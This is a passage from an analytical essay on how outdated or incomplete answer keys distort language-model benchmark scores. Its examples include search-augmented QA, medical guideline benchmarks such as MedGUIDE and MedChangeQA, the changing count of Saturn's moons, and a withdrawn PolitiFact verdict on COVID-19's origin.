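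Similar reversals appear in the published results, at least among the time-sensitive questions. When the models answered BoolQ without passages, Llama 3.1 8B matched the key on 315 of the 450 questions and Qwen2.5-14B matched it on 266. Against the web answers, Qwen led 287 to 259. This shift of 77 equals 2.4 percentage points over all 3,270 questions, so the overall order would change only if Llama's lead on the full set was smaller than that. Qwen also helped choose the web answers, which is another reason for caution. Scoring the same replies with an old and a new key is a cleaner test when both keys come from a trusted source. MedChangeQA, a medical question set, allows this.

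### Models that search the web

A model that searches well should lose more points because of an outdated key than one that answers from memory. If the model always found the current answer, its misleading rate would equal the drift score. A perfect model would score only about 95 percent on BoolQ and 93 percent on TruthfulQA.

Search helps recent models find current answers. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 fast-changing questions from FreshQA and two harder benchmarks, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA. All 13 models improved with search. GPT-5.4 rose from 48.6 to 70.1 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34.0 to 64.6 percent. But the choice of search tool mattered a lot. With DuckDuckGo, GPT-5.4 scored 36.1 percent, which was worse than with no search.

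These questions also had out-of-date keys. Hu and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and attributed 86 percent of the annotation errors to changing facts. In 76 percent of the errors the answer had changed, and in another 10 percent the source page no longer supported the answer. They included the questions with faulty keys in the accuracy figures and separated them out only when analyzing the failures. They also instructed the judge grading FreshQA not to replace the reference answers with newer facts.

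Their statistics allow a rough estimate of how many questions this affected. The judge rejected 43 of GPT-5.4's answers and 51 of Gemini's. The published percentages and significance tests correspond to 18 and 26 failures by the models or their search tools. If the review covered every rejected answer, the other 25 rejections for each model came from faulty keys or grading mistakes, which is about 17 percent of the questions. Giving GPT-5.4 credit for all 25 would raise its score from 70.1 to 87.5 percent, though it may have been wrong on some of them anyway. The share is much higher than in the older benchmarks because the answer to every question here changes quickly.

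Models that can search still sometimes give outdated answers. In a controlled test, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8 percent when it saw only the right pages and 64.6 percent when the researchers mixed in outdated ones. Some of those mistakes would count as correct under an outdated answer key.

In medicine, *AusClinBench* (2026) compares models' answers with current Australian clinical policy. With search, all ten models improved, to between 84 and 95 percent. The improvement extended to questions where the easiest answer to find online was superseded or foreign, although the developers had expected search to do harm there. Without search, the models gave 571 wrong answers, of which the developers could classify 153. About 100 of those stated a superseded Australian rule, so a key written when those rules applied would have marked them correct.

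An outdated answer key would therefore make search look less useful than it is. Neither study measured the size of this effect, because neither deliberately scored its searching models against an outdated key.

### When the reference is right but too short

Correct answers can lose points for reasons other than an out-of-date key, and on some tests old keys are a minor cause. In the October 2026 study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged more than a third of the replies when it had to treat the reference as ground truth. By comparison, out-of-date keys affect around 1 percent of the questions in TriviaQA and 7 percent in TruthfulQA, two of the study's three datasets.

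The size of the problem depends heavily on the grader. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 27 to 29 of each 300 replies. The count was 138 to 175 for a program that tests whether the reference logically supports the reply. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that several studies of hallucination detectors have used for grading, tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting 46 to 81 false replies per model.

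Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors state whether they measure agreement with the reference answer or factual correctness, and that they check any automatic grader against a small set of human labels. That check would catch a grader that marks answers down for extra detail. It would be less useful for finding out-of-date keys, because the human annotators in this study also started from the reference answer. Judging by the reported drift scores, about 8 of the 199 questions taken from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA had out-of-date keys. To catch those, the annotators would have had to look up the current answer before reading the key.

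## What happens to medical answer keys when guidelines are revised?

Many medical benchmarks take their reference answers from clinical guidelines, in which a professional body tells doctors what to do for each kind of patient. When the body publishes a new version, some of those answers no longer match its recommendations. Out-of-date answers reportedly affect less than 10 percent of all questions in the popular general-knowledge benchmarks, but more than half of the questions in one lung-cancer set.

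### From a guideline to an exam question

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centers, publishes its guidelines as decision trees. A doctor starts with the diagnosis, follows the branches that match the patient's test results and earlier treatment, and ends at a recommended next step. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turned 55 of these trees, covering 17 cancers, into 7,747 multiple-choice questions.

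The researchers had GPT-4o list every path through each tree and checked the paths by hand. A group of language models then described a patient who fits each path, leaving out the path's last step. The answer options are all the endpoints of the tree, and the keyed answer is the endpoint of the patient's path.

This process produced 16,000 questions. Six medical experts scored 500 of them, and a model trained on those scores rated the rest. These ratings helped the researchers decide which half to keep. One criterion was whether the keyed answer was clinically accurate, so the filter could remove answers that were wrong at the time, but not answers that a later guideline version would overturn.

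In the published example, the question asks for "the appropriate next step" for a man with relapsed leukemia, without naming a guideline or a date. Most exam questions have this form. The reader can't tell that the answer depends on the guideline version.

### One case, before and after

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a 61-year-old woman who has never smoked and has lung cancer that has spread to her liver. The tumor has a mutation in the HER2 gene, and she has had no drug treatment yet. The five answer options include "systemic therapy", meaning standard drug treatment, and "zongertinib or systemic therapy". Zongertinib is a pill that targets HER2.

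Under the earlier guideline version, the right answer was systemic therapy. The latest version adds zongertinib as a first choice, so the right answer is now "zongertinib or systemic therapy", which the old key would mark wrong.

The question almost certainly didn't appear in MedGUIDE in this form. It is about the options "according to the latest version", and American regulators first approved zongertinib in August 2025, three months after MedGUIDE came out. A decision tree from 2024 would have had an endpoint for systemic therapy but probably none for zongertinib. A doctor who followed the latest guideline would probably still have chosen the keyed answer to the original question, because it had no better option.

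A guideline revision can also leave the answer unchanged. In another case from Huang and colleagues, a man treated for liver cancer two years ago has a clear ultrasound and a normal blood test, and the keyed answer is to repeat both in six months. The latest version of the guideline changes the definition of a high-risk patient, but this patient still follows the same path to the same answer.

Other revisions reverse the old advice. In 2024 the European Association of Urology recommended that doctors consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced bladder cancer. It dropped the recommendation in 2025, after the drug's American approval for that cancer was withdrawn, so an answer key that names this drug is now wrong.

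Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes from 308 pairs of successive guideline versions, an average of between five and six per update. Nearly a third (541) were additions, which often leave existing answers correct. The next largest groups were changes to diagnosis (177), procedures (164), doses or schedules (152), and the strength or certainty of a recommendation (149). A change in strength may not affect a multiple-choice key, but a new dose would make the keyed answer to any question about the old dose wrong.

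### How much of MedGUIDE is out of date

Huang and colleagues had experts compare the MedGUIDE questions on two cancers, which were based on 2024 NCCN guidelines, with the latest versions about two years later. The experts found that 92.2 percent of the questions on hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, still agreed with the guidelines, but only 43.8 percent of those on non-small-cell lung cancer did. The NCCN updates its liver guideline one to three times a year and its lung guideline four to six times.

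The loss can be so large partly because MedGUIDE has about 140 questions per decision tree, so revising one endpoint that many questions share can make dozens of reference answers wrong.

The audit covered only two of the 17 cancers, so the share for MedGUIDE as a whole is unknown. Researchers still use the full set, and *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), published in October, tested models on all 7,747 questions. It also used MEGA-CDP, a benchmark that gives the model the relevant guideline along with each patient record. MEGA-CDP's answer key stays correct for the supplied text even after the guideline is superseded, as BoolQ's does for its passages.

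### How long recommendations last

Researchers measured how quickly medical advice goes out of date long before anyone used it to test language models. In 2001, Shekelle and colleagues reviewed 17 guidelines from a US government health agency and judged that seven needed a major update and six a minor one. They estimated that one in ten such guidelines is out of date after 3.6 years, and half are after 5.8 years.

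A single recommendation stays valid longer than a whole guideline, because a guideline needs an update as soon as a few of its recommendations do. *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines* (2014), by Martínez García and colleagues, followed 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines. The table shows the share still valid after each year and the implied yearly loss.

| Years after writing | Still valid | Lost during the year, as a share of those left |
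|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 81.3% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 4.3% |

A mixture of fast-changing and slow-changing advice would be expected to produce this falling rate, although each yearly step rests on fewer than ten recommendations and could be chance. After two years, 14 percent of these recommendations were out of date, compared with 8 percent of MedGUIDE's liver questions and 56 percent of its lung questions. The methods differ, since the Spanish study checked whether new evidence called for a change and the MedGUIDE audit checked whether the guideline had changed. Even so, the average is a poor guide to any one field. Lung cancer has had many new drugs in a short time, so a benchmark about it needs checking far more often than one about, say, back pain.

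### Re-checks of MedQA

MedQA, one of the most widely used medical benchmarks, takes its questions from American licensing exams. These exams mostly test long-established knowledge, so their questions should go out of date more slowly than questions about cancer treatment. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues at Google, 2024) reports the most thorough re-check of MedQA. At least three US physicians answered each test question, judged the reference answer and noted any missing information.

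The researchers concluded that 7.4 percent of the questions were unfit for testing. Of all the questions, 3.8 percent lacked necessary information such as a figure, 2.9 percent probably had a wrong reference answer, and 0.7 percent had more than one defensible answer.

Only the 2.9 percent could include out-of-date keys, and these categories don't separate them from answers that were wrong from the start. The re-check therefore found at most about 2.9 percent of keys to be out of date, and probably fewer. It may have missed some, because a physician who knew only the old rule would have approved an out-of-date answer. For MedQA, missing information seems to be a bigger problem than out-of-date answers.

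### Training a model on current guidance

If a key is out of date, teaching a model the current guidance should lower the model's score. Huang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They wrote 2,530 training questions from the 2026 NCCN guidelines, concentrating on recommendations the model had rejected when asked. They trained four copies of the model, each on a different question format.

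The extended matching question (EMQ) format, in which several patients share one list of possible answers, worked best. The other three formats were questions with several correct options, fill-in-the-blank questions and short-answer questions. The researchers tested each copy on MedGUIDE and on SEER-Bench, a new set of questions about cancer staging. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

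| Training format | MedGUIDE liver | MedGUIDE lung | SEER-Bench liver | SEER-Bench lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 32.7 | 63.9 | 44.8 |
| Extended matching | 82.1 | 23.2 | 80.8 | 58.4 |
| Several correct options | 72.6 | 24.7 | 78.6 | 56.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 66.4 | 28.7 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| Short answer | 67.9 | 26.8 | 74.2 | 53.2 |

Training lowered all four scores on the MedGUIDE lung cancer questions and raised every other score. The formats also ranked in exactly opposite order on the MedGUIDE liver and lung cancer questions. An out-of-date key would produce this pattern, which is hard to explain if training merely confused the model. Most of the published scores fit totals of 84 liver questions and 336 lung questions. If those totals are right, EMQ training increased the number of answers marked correct by 16 on the liver questions and reduced it by 32 on the lung questions.

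The low lung score is weaker evidence of up-to-date knowledge than it looks. The EMQ copy scored 23.2 percent, although 43.8 percent of the keys are sound, so it answered at most 53 percent of the sound questions correctly. MediTron-70B, an older medical model that had no training on the new guidance, scored 23.6 percent, so a model can score about this low without knowing the current guidance. AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts in a model, lowered the lung score to 20.8 percent but also lowered the liver score to 55.7 percent, which suggests that it damaged the model more generally.

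Separate scores for the lung questions with current and outdated keyed answers would settle much of this. If training works as intended, scores should rise on the questions with current answers and fall on those with outdated ones. Grading the same replies against a corrected key would be even better, and MedChangeQA makes that possible for research evidence from Cochrane reviews.

Huang and colleagues report the same pattern for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its published scores differ from Qwen's too regularly to look like the results of a separate experiment. Across nine methods, every SEER-Bench score in the Llama table is exactly 0.4 points above the matching Qwen score. Every liver score is exactly 4.0 points higher, and eight of the nine lung scores are exactly 3.7 points higher.

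The exception is the fill-in-the-blank format, which scores 42.4 percent on the lung questions and would score 32.4 if it followed the pattern. The 42.4 is the only lung score in either table that rises after training, so this apparent finding may come from a typing error. The paper's significance tests for Llama also imply slightly different gaps from the table, such as 2.8 points between two formats instead of 3.1. Perhaps the table contains the wrong numbers and the correct ones are elsewhere. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the lung result depends on one small model.

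### SEER-Bench

SEER-Bench is meant to be the up-to-date alternative. SEER is the US government's cancer registry program, and its records describe each tumor and give its stage. Huang and colleagues drew 200 records for each of 16 groups of cancers and had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn them into patient descriptions. Each description leaves out the tumor category, the lymph-node category, the presence of distant spread or the overall stage, and the model under test must work out what is missing. Physicians checked all 3,200 items and kept 1,992.

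EMQ training raised Qwen3-4B's score on this benchmark from 57.6 to 64.8 percent, compared with 65.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 67.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On a stricter measure that also requires sound reasoning, the trained model scored 59.6 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 63.4 percent.

It is less clear that SEER-Bench measures whether a model is up to date. Huang and colleagues sorted the cases by how the staging rules had changed. If their definitions mean what they appear to, going back to an earlier rule would change the answer in only 2.5 percent of cases, or about 50. EMQ training raised accuracy on those cases from 56 to 62 percent, a gain of three cases, so most of the overall improvement probably comes from better staging in general.

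The benchmark may itself contain some out-of-date answers. Its reference answers come from registry records of cancers diagnosed up to 2023, but new staging rules for lung cancer took effect on 1 January 2025. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a 3.5 cm tumor that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, on the same side as the tumor, was stage IIIA under the old rules and is stage IIIB under the new ones.

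A registry record from 2023 would presumably list stage IIIA. The physicians compared each item with the latest NCCN guideline, so they may have removed such cases. If they did, the key is current, but the benchmark no longer includes the lung cases that would best reveal outdated knowledge.

### Offering the old and the new answer together

A more direct approach is to name the guideline in the question and offer both the old and new advice as answer choices. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, did this in their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench. They collected more than 20,000 guideline articles, used language models to link successive versions from the same organization, and extracted 721 recommendations that had changed. Each question offers the current recommendation, the previous one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't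 know".

One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver, and asks whether she is obese. The patient and the answer options stay the same, but the right answer depends on the year given in the question. She isn't obese under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, because her BMI is below 25, but she is under the 2024 version, because doctors must also consider measures such as waist size and the effects on her health.

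The table shows how often five of the 14 models chose each recommendation when the question named the newer guideline.

| Model | Chose the current recommendation | Chose the prior recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% |

These figures also show how an old key can change a ranking. Grading the same replies against the prior recommendations would lower GPT-5's score from 71 to 15 percent and put Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models in the study, first. The example is extreme because every recommendation has changed and the answer choices include both the old and new versions. GPT-4o would score badly with either key, mainly because it answered "I don't know" to 37 percent of the questions.

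Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new advice appears in fewer documents than advice that authors have cited for years.

When the question named the older guideline, the models' accuracy was only 25 to 54 percent of what it was for the newer one. In a separate test, GPT-5 scored 79.7 percent on the newer guidelines and 37.7 percent on the older ones. With ToolUniverse, a set of biomedical search tools, those scores rose to 85.3 and 51.9 percent. With another system, Biomni, the score on older guidelines rose to 43.6 percent, but the score on newer ones fell to 76.6 percent. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved other pages, which may have caused the error.

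Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new statement in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched its agreement from the old statement to the new one at the right time for only 3.6 percent of the guideline pairs, which fits 2 out of 55, and its answers followed no consistent pattern for 78 percent. This test is probably too harsh. Each pair involves 54 replies, so a few stray ones may hide an otherwise consistent pattern. Some questions also have no proper answer, because they start in 2000 and the oldest guideline in the benchmark dates from 2001.

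In *SentryLine*, Kumar, Najpande and colleagues (2026) wrote open-ended questions with a similar aim, based on American Society of Clinical Oncology guidelines. Some of the questions mention an outdated standard alongside the current one. For example, a 2019 revision of the society's breast-cancer guideline changed the threshold for chemotherapy set in 2016.

On these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fully correct answers 56.5 percent of the time from memory. Three ordinary search methods lowered that to between 43.5 and 50.9 percent, while SentryLine, a system that looks for superseded advice, raised it to 59.3 percent. With DeepSeek-R1, however, one of the ordinary methods scored 62.0 percent and SentryLine scored 50.9 percent. A system built to track guideline versions therefore doesn't reliably help with this kind of question.

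### Why GPT-5.4 does well on the lung questions

In the MedGUIDE experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 82.1 percent on the lung questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1 percent. These scores are hard to reconcile with the audit, which found that only 43.8 percent of the keys agree with the latest guideline. Even if GPT-5.4 matched every key that agrees with the guideline, it must have matched at least 68 percent of the keys that the experts counted as out of date.

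When Guan and colleagues offered GPT-5 a current and a prior recommendation side by side, it chose the prior one only 15 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 may be repeating old guidance, but it is a newer model and would have to behave very differently from GPT-5 to reach 68 percent. However, the questions in Guan and colleagues' study named the guideline's year, which may have steered GPT-5 toward the current answer.

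*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) points to the same conclusion and uses GPT-5.4 itself. The model answered 160 questions from memory about four recent European Society of Cardiology guidelines. A second model compared each claim with the guideline text and flagged 606 as wrong, and the researchers checked every flag by hand.

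The auditors found that 284 of the flagged claims were real errors and 235 were mistakes by the checking model. Another 50 reflected a different source, and 37 reflected a different version of the guideline. Version differences therefore explained about 10 percent of the cases where GPT-5.4 did depart from the guideline. The count includes repeated checks of the same answers, and the auditors may have classified some half-remembered old thresholds as plain errors. Still, the result doesn't suggest that GPT-5.4 mostly recites superseded advice.

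It seems more likely that the keyed option is often still the best one available. MedGUIDE's options all come from the old tree, so the new recommendation may not be among them, as in the HER2 case. An expert would rightly say that such a question no longer agrees with the guideline, but a well-informed model would still choose the keyed answer as the closest match. If this is common, the 56 percent figure fairly measures how much the guidance has changed but overstates how often the key marks a correct choice wrong.

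Some questions may also reveal their answers. In the leukemia example from Li and colleagues, the description includes "the plan is to initiate arsenic trioxide for a total of six cycles." The question then asks for the appropriate treatment, and the keyed option is arsenic trioxide, so a strong reader could answer correctly without knowing any guideline. MedGUIDE has also been public since May 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro both took the test and graded the MedGUIDE answers, but there is little room for favoritism in grading when the answer is one of a few listed options.

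These explanations don't fit easily with the drop in Qwen3-4B's score. If the keyed option is usually still the best choice, learning the current guidance shouldn't lower a model's score. When the answer it has just learned is missing from the options, a small model may pick another one that sounds modern, but this is a guess that the experiment can't confirm.

Clinicians could settle this with little effort by using the latest guideline to answer the lung questions, choosing only from the listed options. The share of questions on which they reject the keyed option would be the true drift score, which could be far below 56 percent.

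### Using a model to rewrite the key

Clinicians' time is expensive, so some researchers have started to automate the updates. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,586 questions built from the March 2026 versions of the NCCN guidelines. When a guideline changes, the benchmark's developers can rerun the whole process to generate new questions instead of writing them by hand. Five of the eight steps use a language model.

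The results from Zeng and colleagues show that such a process could go wrong when a model recognizes a change in guidance but does not fully apply it. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, and used GPT-5 to grade the models' recommendations. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0 percent of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6 percent, but fully applied the revision in only 77.9 percent. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8, 80.2 and 58.5 percent.

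Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9 percent of its answers. More often, it left out a condition, applied only part of the change or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. Telling it to prioritize the revised evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3 percent but made no clear difference to how often it applied the whole revision.

Some of these omissions are harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, in a sample chosen to contain more failures than usual, and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically incorrect. A missing condition can matter more in an answer key than in conversation. If a revised guideline recommends a drug only for patients with a certain mutation, and the rewritten key omits the mutation, a model that correctly doesn't recommend the drug for patients without it will be marked wrong.

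## What happens when research evidence or a scientific estimate is revised?

Clinical guidelines rest on research, and researchers revise their conclusions as new trials come in. The treatment still works as well as it did before; only the evidence about it has changed. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built two question sets from medical evidence. The smaller one stores an old verdict and the latest one for each question, so anyone can grade the same replies against both.

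### From Cochrane reviews to an answer key

The questions come from Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews. Reviewers gather the studies on one question, judge their quality and draw a conclusion from all of them together. Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information.

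The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Two annotators, one a physician, checked 100 of them and judged 95 percent of the questions and 92 percent of the labels correct. A common error was confusing "refuted", meaning good studies found no benefit, with "not enough information", meaning there are too few good studies to tell.

Most of the reviews (12,122) were never updated. The other 4,379 covered 1,535 questions, each reviewed between two and nine times. The verdict changed on 512 of those questions (a third), which make up MedChangeQA. The annotators checked all 512 labels by hand. The one-third rate probably doesn't apply to the reviews without an update, since Cochrane reviewers have more reason to return to a question when new trials have appeared.

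One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeat urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for large, properly randomized studies, so the label was "not enough information". The label is now "supported" because by 2019 the reviewers had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and comes with more resistant bacteria.

Every question in MedChangeQA changed its label, so the breakdown of changes can be worked out from the published totals. The verdict changed from "not enough information" to supported or refuted on 237 questions (46 percent), and from supported or refuted to "not enough information" on 160 (31 percent). The remaining 115 changed from supported to refuted or the reverse.

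More research can make a verdict less certain. In 2014 a review found that probiotics prevent a serious bowel disease in premature babies and strongly supported a change in practice. The 2023 version rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and recommended further large trials, so the label changed from "supported" to "not enough information". That label is debatable, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to choose a definite verdict even where certainty was low. Some of the 512 changes may depend on how uncertain the evidence had to be before the labeler chose "not enough information".

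The larger set keeps superseded reviews alongside their replacements. Between 512 and about 1,800 of its labels (3 to 11 percent) differ from the latest verdict on the same question. The antibiotics question appears with both labels and no date, so a model that gives the same answer each time must get at least one wrong.

### Grading the same answers twice

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models for a label and a short explanation, without giving them any documents. The table shows the models' macro F1 scores on MedChangeQA under each key, out of 100. Macro F1 averages the scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The last column shows how often each model's answer matched the old label.

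| Model | F1, old labels | F1, latest labels | Answers matching the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |

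GPT-4o leads Llama 3.3 by 7.4 points with the old labels but trails it by 3.0 with the latest ones. Llama rises from last place to second and GPT-4o falls from third to seventh, although the answers from both models are the same. Both keys come from the same source and people have checked them, so this is a clean test of whether updating the labels can reverse a ranking, which the general-knowledge audit could not provide.

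But the scores are too low to show much about which model has more knowledge. Choosing among the three labels at random would score about 33 on either key. GPT-4o scores below that on the latest labels, and Llama scores well below it on the old ones. BioMistral, a medical model from February 2024, comes first under both keys, ahead of models many times its size. With only 512 questions, Llama's 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

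The models are also old, released between August 2023 and January 2025, and current models may do much better. The reversal still shows that changing the answer key can change the ranking of real models.

### What a match with an old label means

Vladika and colleagues interpret a higher score on the old labels as a sign of outdated knowledge, and conclude that all eight models rely on it. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, because a model may have misunderstood the question. A bias toward one label can also raise a model's score on the old labels.

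The old key labels 237 questions "not enough information", and the latest key labels 160 that way. A program that always gave this answer would match 46 percent of the old labels, more than any of the eight models did, but only 31 percent of the latest ones. By the paper's measure, the program would look badly out of date, although it uses no evidence.

Some models favor one answer. In *MedREQAL*, Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2024) tested six models on 2,786 questions from Cochrane reviews, with "supported," "refuted" and "not enough information" as the possible answers. GPT-4 answered "supported" 1,835 times and "refuted" only 5 times, while Mixtral answered "not enough information" 2,030 times. Mixtral had the highest accuracy, 62 percent, but answering "not enough information" every time would have scored 74 percent. The models often confused "not enough information" with "refuted"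 even when they recalled the right evidence.

A similar habit probably helped Llama 3.3 in the later study. Its published recall and match rates imply that it answered "not enough information" on at most 26 percent of the 237 questions where the old key has that label. For GPT-4o, the share was between 29 and 51 percent. Llama's answers may reflect the newer evidence on some of those questions, or it may just rarely use the label, whatever the evidence. A program that never used the label and guessed between the other two would gain 3.5 F1 points when the key changed. Llama gained 7.4, so the habit could account for about half of its gain.

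The models' explanations are sometimes better evidence. On the probiotics question, Mistral answered "supported" and cited a 2014 Cochrane review, so it was clearly using old information. On a question about preventive malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease, the verdict changed from "not enough information" in 2006 to "supported" in 2019. Llama answered "refuted", which matches neither verdict, yet the paper presents the reply as an example of outdated knowledge. Explanations can't provide this evidence for every model, because GPT-4o mentioned Cochrane in only 2 of its 16,501 replies on the full set.

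Two other findings make it plausible that models repeat older conclusions they learned in training. On MedRevQA, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, although the models' training data ran into 2023. Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training text of OLMo 2 and found that the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of recent ones, so a model would have seen the older conclusions more often.

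The decline by year may have another cause. In MedREQAL, which covers reviews from 2018 to 2023, 74 percent of the labels are "not enough information", compared with 42 percent in MedRevQA. Different models generated the two sets of labels, so the labeling may explain the gap. But if recent reviews do reach that conclusion more often, a model that rarely gives that answer would score worse on recent questions regardless of what it learned in training.

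Vladika and colleagues found that models scored higher on MedChangeQA when the prompt for each question included the abstract of the first PubMed search result. They graded the replies against the latest labels. GPT-4o's score rose from 31.1 to 39.8 and Qwen's from 26.0 to 42.2. Qwen was the smallest of the five models tested this way and scored highest. Even 42 is a low score, though, and the first search result may not be the latest review.

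### Saturn's moons

Revisions to scientific estimates can be much larger and more frequent than revisions in medicine. The count of Saturn's moons reached 82 in 2019, 146 in 2023 and 274 in March 2025, when astronomers announced 128 at once (Andrews, 2025, in National Geographic). A year later, *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn* (Cooper, 2026) reported another 11, for a total of 285.

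That figure may already be too low. NASA JPL's *Planetary Satellite Discovery Circumstances*, a running list of officially recognized moons, has 460. Cooper's figures total 437 when counted the same way, without Earth's moon but with Pluto's five. Of the 23 additions, 14 are Jupiter's, and some of the other nine may be Saturn's.

Whether 82 was ever the correct answer to "How many moons does Saturn have?" depends on how one reads the question. If it means the moons that astronomers have recognized, 82 was correct from 2019 until the next discovery. On a literal reading, 82 was always wrong, because the new moons, which are only about three kilometers across, were in orbit long before anyone saw them.

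The answer to a question about rank can go out of date in the same way. The answer to "Which planet has the most known moons?" was Saturn in 2019, Jupiter when its count rose to 92 in 2023, and Saturn again later that year. A key written early in 2023 would have been out of date within months, even though neither planet had changed.

Even the credit for a discovery can change. UBC News updated its announcement *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons* (2025) within days, after the clearing house for such discoveries linked 21 of the moons to lost ones that astronomers had observed from 2004 onwards. Official credit for those 21 then went to S. Sheppard and colleagues.

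The nearest documented case of a language dataset storing an old count is a collection of passages without an answer key. *Contrastive Multi-document Question Generation* (2019), a study of programs that write questions, includes a group of passages for the query "number of saturn's moons". Two of them give 62, a third gives at least 150 "moons and moonlets", of which 53 have formal names, and a fourth says astronomers had found 18 by 1997. Anyone building a key from these passages would have to choose a date and decide what counts as a moon.

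The count of known moons has mostly gone up, so a maintainer can guess that an old answer is too low. The direction of the error can't be guessed this way for other estimates. For example, nothing about the UN's earlier figure for Moldova's population suggested that the next one would be much lower.

### A withdrawn fact-check

Many datasets of true and false claims copy their labels from fact-checking journalists, who sometimes withdraw a verdict. In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on American television that the COVID-19 virus was "man-made" and "created in the lab". *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (Funke, 2020) rated the claim "Pants on Fire", the lowest rating used by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Funke relied on researchers who said that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation.

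On 17 May 2021 PolitiFact's editors removed the fact-check from their database. In a note above the archived text, they explained that scientists now disputed the claim more widely. The editors now considered it "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", but they did not conclude that Yan was right. In MedRevQA's terms, the label changed from "refuted" to "not enough information".

The claim that people made the virus differs from the claim that it escaped from a laboratory, because a natural virus could also escape. According to the original article, the evidence against manipulation didn't exclude an escape. If the verdict on manipulation was sound, a dataset that uses one label for both claims would have been wrong about one of them even in 2020.

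Several datasets copy verdicts from fact-checkers, and a copy could keep a verdict after it has been withdrawn. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) introduced a test set of 340 COVID-19 claims taken from PolitiFact, 263 of them labeled false and 77 true. The set dates from June 2020, before the verdict on Yan, so it can't include that verdict, but a later set made the same way could. The editors' note is on PolitiFact's website, and nothing in the method would alert someone who had already downloaded the labels. The set also reduces the site's six ratings to two, which leaves no label for a claim in dispute.

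*FacTeR-Check* (2021), which describes an automated fact-checking system, comes closer. Its list of hoaxes from October 2021 includes "Coronavirus was made in a Chinese lab". PolitiFact had withdrawn its verdict on almost the same claim five months earlier. But the label comes from three Latin American fact-checkers rather than PolitiFact, and they may have stood by their own verdicts.

Researchers also use misinformation labels as training data. In *Not cool, calm or collected*, Asher, Bohlman and Kleyensteuber (2023) trained a misinformation detector on part of COVID-HeRA, a collection of 61,286 tweets that two people had labeled by hand. They named the virus's origins as a common topic of COVID-19 misinformation. An outdated label does more harm in training data than in a test, because a detector trained on it will keep flagging a claim after experts have stopped calling it false.

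These datasets show that people copy fact-checkers' labels, and that verdicts on the same subject as PolitiFact's withdrawn one remained in use after at least one organization had changed its position. None of the datasets has been shown to contain the PolitiFact verdict itself.

### BioASQ Synergy

An alternative is to leave a question open until the evidence settles. BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering, has done this since late 2020 in a task called Synergy. *BioASQ Synergy* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. One example question is "What is the origin of COVID-19?"

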